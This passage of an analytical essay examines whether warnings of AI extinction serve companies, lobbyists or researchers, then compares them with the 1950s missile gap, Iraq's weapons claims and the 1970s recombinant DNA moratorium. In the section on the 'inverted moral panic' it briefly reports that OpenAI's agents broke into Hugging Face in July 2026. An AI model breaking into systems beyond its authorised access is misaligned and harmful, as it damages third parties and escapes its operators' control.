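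Those falls are weak evidence against the idea that alarm raises the price of AI shares, because the companies that fell were not the ones that had given the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so they had no share price. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, gained 1.6 per cent that morning, and Alphabet, which has one in Anthropic, gained almost 2 per cent. Amazon, also a big investor in Anthropic, fell. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst, Gil Luria, who thought that in a slowdown the cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they had. Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) quotes a strategist at HSBC who said that a slower build-out might eventually help AI companies' profits. Other news may also have affected prices, since oil had passed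 $108 a barrel and traders expected interest rates to rise that week. The day's prices are therefore better evidence about who would lose money in a slowdown than about whether fear sells AI.

Altman's postponement of OpenAI's stock-market listing also counts slightly against the advertising theory, because a company using fear to attract investors would want to sell them shares while it had their attention. But the listing is only postponed, and Mint's *US market crash* notes that investors still expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to list eventually.

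The biggest problem with explaining the warnings by this motive is that many people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil-society groups signed the May 2023 statement alongside the executives. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to advertise, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The motive may still explain why executives repeat the warning and why newspapers then print it.

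### Rules that keep competitors out

A company aiming at regulatory capture would likely support rules that are cheap for it and expensive for smaller rivals. AI developers now have a long enough record in the United States to check whether they have done this.

| Measure | What developers did | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic got it softened, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
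| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted companies that met federal or European standards to count as compliant. | Frontier developers, above all those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. | Mostly auditors |
| Federal safety rules, not yet written | OpenAI asked Congress for them in September 2026. | Probably the developers of the most capable models |

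SB 1047 would have made developers write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Its cost threshold exempted nearly every start-up, so it would have done little for a large company that wanted to burden its rivals with rules, and most of the large companies fought it. Andreessen's investment firm also fought it, arguing that start-ups would suffer anyway if the makers of big open-source models stopped releasing them. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some whose employers opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

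Anthropic's part was more ambiguous. It asked the bill's author to drop a planned state agency and to limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened, and he largely agreed. Requests like these are what critics mean when they say that companies shape the rules, but Anthropic's changes weakened the bill for every developer it covered, which does nothing to shut out a competitor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting.

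OpenAI gave up much less by supporting the two laws of 2026. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with Californian law. The duties fall on the auditors. Developers don't have to commission an audit, and may reduce their legal liability if they do, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 53 requires more of developers. They must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

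On the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Rules based on what a model can do would apply to OpenAI and a few rivals well before they applied to a start-up. But a federal law might also override stricter state laws, and OpenAI had asked the White House for such an override in March 2025. By the end of September 2026, leading AI executives were in Washington endorsing a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

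This mostly looks like ordinary lobbying. Developers tend to support rules that place little burden on them, though Anthropic has gone somewhat further than the others. It is weak evidence that they talk about extinction to get the rules they want. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Yet by September 2026 he was backing Amodei's warning. If the warnings had been a way to get a licensing agency, he should have lost interest in them when he stopped wanting one.

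### Money and influence for people who study the danger

Researchers and campaigners can also gain from warning about AI. If grants explain their warnings, they should have started worrying when the funding arrived, and scientists who don't depend on that funding should be much less worried.

The AI warnings certainly have money behind them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has given hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety work, mostly through the foundation Open Philanthropy, and was an early investor in Anthropic. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. The *Washington Post* ran an article that year on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that kind of criticism, objects that the article dismissed the risk as purely hypothetical.

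Financial interest doesn't explain the timing of the warnings very well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about dangerous superintelligence by 2003, when hardly anyone would pay for such work. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 per cent. Respondents risked nothing by giving a number, and 5 per cent is far from a prediction of doom, but grant income can't explain the result, because most AI researchers don't live on safety grants.

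Funders may also make the worried side larger and louder without anyone changing their mind or saying anything insincere. A foundation that believes in the danger gives money to people who already believe in it, who can then hire staff, publish papers and advise politicians. So the number of institutes that warn about AI is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Talk of extinction seems to be a fairly inefficient way to gain influence, at least with the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI,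 so they want to know which messages work. Campaigners who cared only about influence would presumably switch to those subjects. But officials may respond differently, and a warning that fails to concern the public can still get someone a meeting with a minister.

### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of distraction, a charge that concerns the effect of the warnings as well as the motive behind them. *Nature* also made the charge of distraction in a 2023 editorial, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has made it repeatedly.

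Swoboda and colleagues set it out as a formal argument with two premises. According to the first premise, talk about existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer that discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

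The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute at least one premise, and Swoboda and colleagues dispute both.

They accept that investment has grown, but attribute the growth to ChatGPT and add that investors' money could pay for work on both present and future harms. They say that executives are prominent because those executives were already rich and powerful, and that such people in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. They find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. As a counterexample, they cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate output of the company's image generator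 unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also note that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one about catastrophe.

They reject the second premise because attention is not a fixed quantity, and concern about one kind of risk can spread to another. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to stop a system that people could no longer control. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

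The legislative evidence is the strongest. One embarrassed statement about an image generator is weak evidence of how executives usually talk, and a lack of evidence that alarm increased investment doesn't show that it had no effect. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, has an interest in the conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the March 2023 letter. But readers can check the premises themselves, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of the argument experimentally.

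*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much they would matter.

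Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. One result from the second experiment suggested that the headlines might distract from immediate harms. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

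This is good evidence that a few headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. It doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage, and none of the participants was allocating a research budget or drafting a law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. One case is California, where the legislature finished passing dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August 2026. Heavy news coverage of extinction that September didn't keep Governor Newsom from signing some that had nothing to do with it, including a law against firing or disciplining workers solely on the decision of an automated system and another that requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

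### The inverted moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix combine advertising, capture and distraction in their claim that AI is an inverted moral panic, in which the makers of the software raise the alarm and the folk devil is an imaginary, hyper-capable version of it. Executives at these companies also ask for enormous investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build that version before China does. In Luccioni and LaCroix's account, the warnings and the requests are consistent, because the executives use the danger to justify spending more on a safe version of the technology and the promised benefits to justify letting their companies build it.

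After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI made a failure of corporate security sound like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather examine the break-in under the ordinary rules on product safety and cybersecurity. Describing software as an independent agent can indeed help its maker avoid blame, whether or not the software is dangerous.

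Evidence in the same paper weakens the inversion as an explanation of the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix report that most Americans oppose building more data centres, and that authorities from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily halted construction. If AI companies spread fear in order to build faster, the strategy has worked badly. Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that the protesters are angry about water, electricity and jobs, and they do call the resistance a direct reaction to material conditions. But then much of the public anger responds to real problems and wasn't manufactured by executives. The executives didn't invent the catastrophic warnings either, but took them over from academics. The inversion describes who now has the largest audience for those warnings, but it explains their origin much less convincingly.

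### Motives for denying the danger

The people who call the warnings inflated also have interests, some of them very large. Nvidia's revenue rose from $130.5 billion to $215.9 billion in one financial year, largely because companies were buying chips for AI, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development Rattle*. Nvidia was also reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Jensen Huang's company might profit from the firm whose warnings he dismisses.

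In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to defeat candidates who want strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Leading the Future resembles fossil-fuel companies' spending to make a danger look smaller more than it resembles anything the advertising theory describes. Brockman's involvement also means that senior people at OpenAI have both warned of extinction and funded opposition to regulation.

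Some sceptics have no such interest in selling chips. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative.

Comparing the two sides' arguments is more useful than comparing their incomes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. For example, LeCun expected that everyone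 would have a personal AI assistant to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email.

The arguments are specific enough for other people to examine without knowing who paid the people making them. However, Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds these views, and anyone can construct a respectable argument for a conclusion that suits them. Guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of experts.

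### Which emergency governments accepted

Warnings about AI and warnings about losing the AI race to China are both attempts at securitisation, and governments could have accepted either, both or neither.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official documents on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured how often pairs of words appeared within the same 15-word stretch of text, on a scale where 0 meant no more often than chance and 1 meant always together. In the EU documents, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52), as it might be in rules about toys or medical devices. In the US documents, it was "robustness" (0.38), an engineering term. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was associated with "stability" (0.24).

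The American result is flimsy because the American texts apparently used "robustness" just once. Each occurrence of a word falls inside 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" appeared in only 15 windows. The contrast between Europe and China is based on more text.

Guo and Zhang start from the view that all three governments have securitised AI, but their findings suggest something closer to the opposite. European officials wanted certificates and technical documentation, and Chinese officials wanted labels on generated content and registration of services. These are ordinary administrative measures, not the emergency ones that securitisation is supposed to bring. Governments seem to have listened to the warnings about AI and passed them to existing departments.

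One notable exception came in October 2023, when President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and within the week he signed another about removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

Guo and Zhang didn't measure fear of losing the AI race, but governments' actions show it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they worried about falling behind. That worry explains the weakening of the Act more directly than Kayser-Bril's account, which relies on talk of extinction. In April 2025 Trump cited the electricity demand of AI data centres when he told officials to make fuller use of emergency powers that keep power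 stations running. His AI plan that July was called "Winning the Race".

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say that the same fear is lowering safety standards for military AI. They compare AI companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power was acceptable. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Even during a nuclear arms race, he thought experts should estimate the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much is tolerable, and point to China when anyone objects.

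They also treat existential risk as part of the same pretext, which is less persuasive. Some executives do argue both that AI may be catastrophic and that democracies must therefore build it first. But asking every laboratory to slow down contradicts the race argument.

Some of those who warn that the United States could lose the AI race to China also stand to gain from the warning. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not. Huang, who wanted permission to sell more chips to China, told the *Financial Times* that November that China was going to win. The competition may well be real even so, and fear of losing it has so far done much more than fear of AI to persuade governments to set ordinary rules aside.

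## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, and this fear shaped American policy. An ICBM could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour, so a large enough lead might let the Soviets destroy American bombers on the ground. Politicians called this supposed lead the missile gap. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have between 140 and 200 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961, when they actually had four. The Air Force, missile manufacturers and John F. Kennedy all gained from the alarm, which makes this an unusually clear case of people benefiting from an overstated technological danger.

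### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote an aide to President Eisenhower who recalled being worried by the evidence that the Soviets could attack with long-range missiles, not by the satellite itself. He was right, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a very long way. But a launch doesn't show how many such rockets a country will build.

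A month later a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's chairman. More than ninety people had worked on it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The panel concluded that a surprise missile attack could cripple the American bomber force by 1959 or 1960, according to a record of the National Security Council's discussion published by the advocacy group ICAAD. The measures it recommended would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Robert Sprague, who ran the panel after Gaither fell ill, headed an electronics company that sold to the military. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, but newspapers soon learned the main points of the report.

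### Estimates of missiles that nobody had seen

The CIA, the State Department and the armed services jointly wrote National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could dissent in a footnote. One of these, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), reported a suspected "crash" programme. It estimated that the Soviets would probably have 10 missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 two or three years later.

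The analysts had chosen the figure of 500 arbitrarily, as a convenient definition of a substantial force, not as a forecast. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) repeated that such numbers represented what Soviet factories and builders could manage, not probable stockpiles. It also acknowledged that the analysts had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. These qualifications were secret. In public, politicians and journalists compared what the Soviets *could* build with what the United States *planned* to build, a comparison that makes almost any rival look frightening. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future".

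The first sign of a slower Soviet programme came from test launches, which American listening posts could detect. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of outside missile experts who met in November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the intelligence agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme.

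American intelligence agencies began to estimate how many missiles the Soviets meant to build, which was the right question but required guessing at Soviet intentions. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a February 1960 estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, based its forecast of 140 to 200 launchers in 1961 partly on how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites. The Air Force's intelligence chief accepted that forecast but thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 launchers by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 350 to 450 by then.

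The change of method looked suspicious in an election year. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee in January 1960 that there was no gap and explained that analysts were now considering Soviet intentions. A week later, Senator Lyndon Johnson, who wanted the Democratic nomination for president, opened a hearing by promising to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

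Meanwhile, nobody could find the missiles. Specialists had argued in the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958) that even a programme on its way to 500 missiles would probably still be too small to detect. This was reasonable then, but became harder to believe as the forecast date approached. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of that size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no trace of them.

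The Air Force had its own list of suspected launch sites, which it gave to the other agencies only after the chairman of their joint missile committee, an Air Force colonel, demanded it. A working group then assessed about 95 locations. It could confirm only the known test range, and it rated four others as possible. The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped the flights after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 that was on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites.

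By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the director of the CIA favoured a forecast of 400 by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. All conceded that they had not positively identified any operational site. The Army's intelligence chief objected, correctly, that much of the evidence was negative and that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed it as insufficient. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that the others thought failing to find missiles did not show that there were none. This view was defensible because so much of the country was unphotographed, but it meant that repeated searches could find nothing without much reducing the forecast.

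### Kennedy and the 1960 election

Kennedy began attacking the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap in a Senate speech in August 1958, and he made it a theme of his presidential campaign. An article reprinted by History News Network reports that 47 per cent of Americans in 1960 believed the Soviets were ahead in producing missiles and rockets. Eisenhower doubted it, but he couldn't publish the U-2 photographs to explain why, so the public couldn't check the evidence. Outsiders today have a similar problem when an AI company describes a model that only its own staff have tested.

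It is hard to say how much Kennedy knew. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, cites a letter showing that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, gave him a briefing in July 1960 that covered Soviet missiles. Dulles endorsed the forecast of 400 launchers only days later, so he is unlikely to have told Kennedy that there was nothing to fear. Some people still treat the briefing as proof that Kennedy lied afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes the milder judgement that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what administration officials told Congress.

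The case against Kennedy is stronger for the period after he took office. In February 1961 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark, and Kennedy then asked Congress for more defence money. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that the administration perpetuated the myth to justify a military build-up. Within months the administration had won two supplementary appropriations, which together increased the defence budget by more than 15 per cent.

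### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the CIA and the Air Force recovered the first film from Corona, a secret satellite that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped its film to earth. Pictures taken that December showed an ICBM site. By the summer of 1961 the pictures were better, and analysts could compare launch sites in the field with the ones they knew at the test range.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States, said in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. Analysts also worked out that an explosion at the test range in October 1960 had involved a new type of missile. The original ICBM was huge and used fuel that crews could not store in it for long, so Soviet leaders had ordered only a few and were waiting for its replacement. Analysts had assumed that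 the Soviets would deploy the original widely because they kept testing it.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers at the time. The table compares the number of launchers the agencies expected with the number that later analysis found.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
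|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

The main figures for August 1960 come from the CIA, and those for mid-1961 come from its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast for 1963 was the first good one. The Corona photographs brought the agencies closer together after three years of argument about Soviet intentions had failed to, though they covered only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force helped to run Corona, but it could not keep the film to itself as it had kept its list of suspected sites. Analysts from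 rival agencies could count the launchers in the same pictures without relying on a theory about what the Soviets wanted. By then the Air Force was almost alone in dissenting.

The photographs also strongly supported the agencies' earlier estimate that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Soviet bombers and submarines could already attack the United States, and the agencies judged that even the tiny ICBM force posed a "grave threat" to some American cities. The United States was ahead in long-range missiles, but a nuclear war would still have killed millions of people on both sides. The collapse of the missile gap therefore did not show that the nuclear danger was a hoax.

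### Inflation, caution or bluff

Historians who suspect that the estimates were deliberately inflated cite the Air Force's financial interest. The Air Force owned both the bombers and the ICBMs, so a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of each. According to Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, the head of its Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy's low estimates were closer to the truth but just as self-interested, because the two services competed with the Air Force for funds and a small Soviet force weakened its case.

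Budgets explain the differences between the agencies much better than they explain the error that all of them made. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was more than 35 times too high. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but an unpublished note from February 1961 supports it. In the note, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that the evidence on deployment was so poor that he would rather have given no numbers. He felt he had to give them because ICBMs were too important to leave out and military planners needed a figure. Cautious people tend to err on the high side when a low estimate could mean losing a nuclear war and a high one would waste money. The historian Lawrence Freedman argued in 1977 that the services also started from different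 images of the enemy. An officer who sincerely believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority would expect them to build the missiles for it.

A third explanation is that the Soviets were bluffing. Of everyone who promoted the missile gap, their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, most clearly knew that it was false. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviets had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He also boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1966, RAND Corporation analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush described how he had used claims about nonexistent missiles to win concessions over Berlin and elsewhere.

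Khrushchev's bluff misled analysts who were already inclined to expect the worst, and their estimates gave the Air Force and Kennedy numbers that suited them. This does not show that Americans invented the gap. The Arms Control Association concedes that the motives of Kennedy and the Air Force are difficult to establish. American analysts also erred in the other direction later in the 1960s, when they underestimated how much the Soviets would sacrifice to match American missiles, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

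### Iraq's weapons

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the US government claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In a 2004 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate had not corrected the claims before the war, since democracies are supposed to be good at exposing weak arguments for war. He argued that the administration could choose which secret intelligence to release, and that the president's office gave its claims an authority that critics lacked. He also argued that the press, independent experts and the opposition party did too little to challenge the administration, and that the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001 made people readier to believe the worst. Contributors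 to a 2009 collection on threat inflation, edited by A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, disagree about whether the cause was mainly strategy, psychology or domestic politics. Unlike in 1960, independent inspectors were already checking the claims. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March they had found no stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The US government argued that Iraq was hiding the weapons, much as the Air Force had argued about Soviet missiles, and invaded before the inspectors could finish.

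## Recombinant DNA: scientists who warned about their own work

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. For example, a biologist can put a human gene into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Drug companies now make insulin this way. The eleven feared that somebody would accidentally create a new disease, and no such outbreak has followed. As with AI, the people who raised the alarm were building the technology themselves, but they could test much of the danger by experiment.

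### The 1974 letter

The alarm began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. His group intended to put some DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped bacterium might spread a cause of cancer. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first. He then consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work that autumn.

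In 1973 two other Californian biologists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, made splicing much easier by using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. When Boyer described this at a conference in June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

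His committee published its answer as a letter in *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

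Berg's committee wrote that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It printed its doubts beside the warning, whereas the analysts who overestimated Soviet missiles had recorded theirs in secret documents. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

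### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. The most detailed account is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the NIH when it wrote the rules that followed, so he is not a neutral witness, but he used the tape recordings and describes the quarrels.

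After a panel of biologists proposed elaborate restrictions on work with bacteria, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which of them had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. The people raising the alarm knew a great deal about DNA but much less about how infections spread, which largely explains why they overestimated the danger.

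On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how an injured laboratory worker might sue them and suggested that the secretary of labor could write their rules. Fredrickson says this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they approved a provisional statement, and only four or five raised their hands against it.

In its final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most work to go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking. The riskiest required air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. The more dangerous work also required "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory.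 Scientists were to avoid a few experiments altogether, such as copying the genes for toxins. The organisers expected to revise all these risk ratings "upward or downward" as they learned more.

The NIH adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference and issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and applied only to federally funded researchers. Congress considered extending them to private companies but never did so.

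### The dispute in Cambridge

The guidelines came out just as Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the dispute in a local newspaper. He had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He held public hearings, where eminent biologists spoke on both sides, and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

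The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study the risk. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the board demanded proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research with some precautions beyond the NIH's, and the council made this law and banned P4 work. The board is useful evidence because most of its members had no research careers to protect, and after examining the scientists' rules for months they came to a fairly similar conclusion.

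Companies later came to like the law. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, one of its executives favoured Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while nearby towns were unpredictable. Biogen also helped revive the ordinance after the city repealed it by mistake. The company wanted certainty before it spent millions of dollars on a building. A critic could cite its support for the law as regulatory capture, but Scheffler doesn't describe an attempt to keep rivals out, and Biogen hadn't raised the alarm, which began several years before the company existed.

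### How biologists tested the danger

Much of the debate was about whether an escaped bacterium could hurt anyone. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. He then bred a weakened version of K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. His version needed nutrients that the gut doesn't supply, and bile killed it. The work changed his mind, and in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into K-12 was much safer than he had thought.

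That June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that K-12 could not turn into a germ that causes epidemics. Some cautioned that this left open whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Their group put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, fed or injected the bacteria into mice, and checked the animals' blood for antibodies, a sign of infection. Working in a P4 laboratory, they deliberately made the sort of organism that the 1974 letter had warned about.

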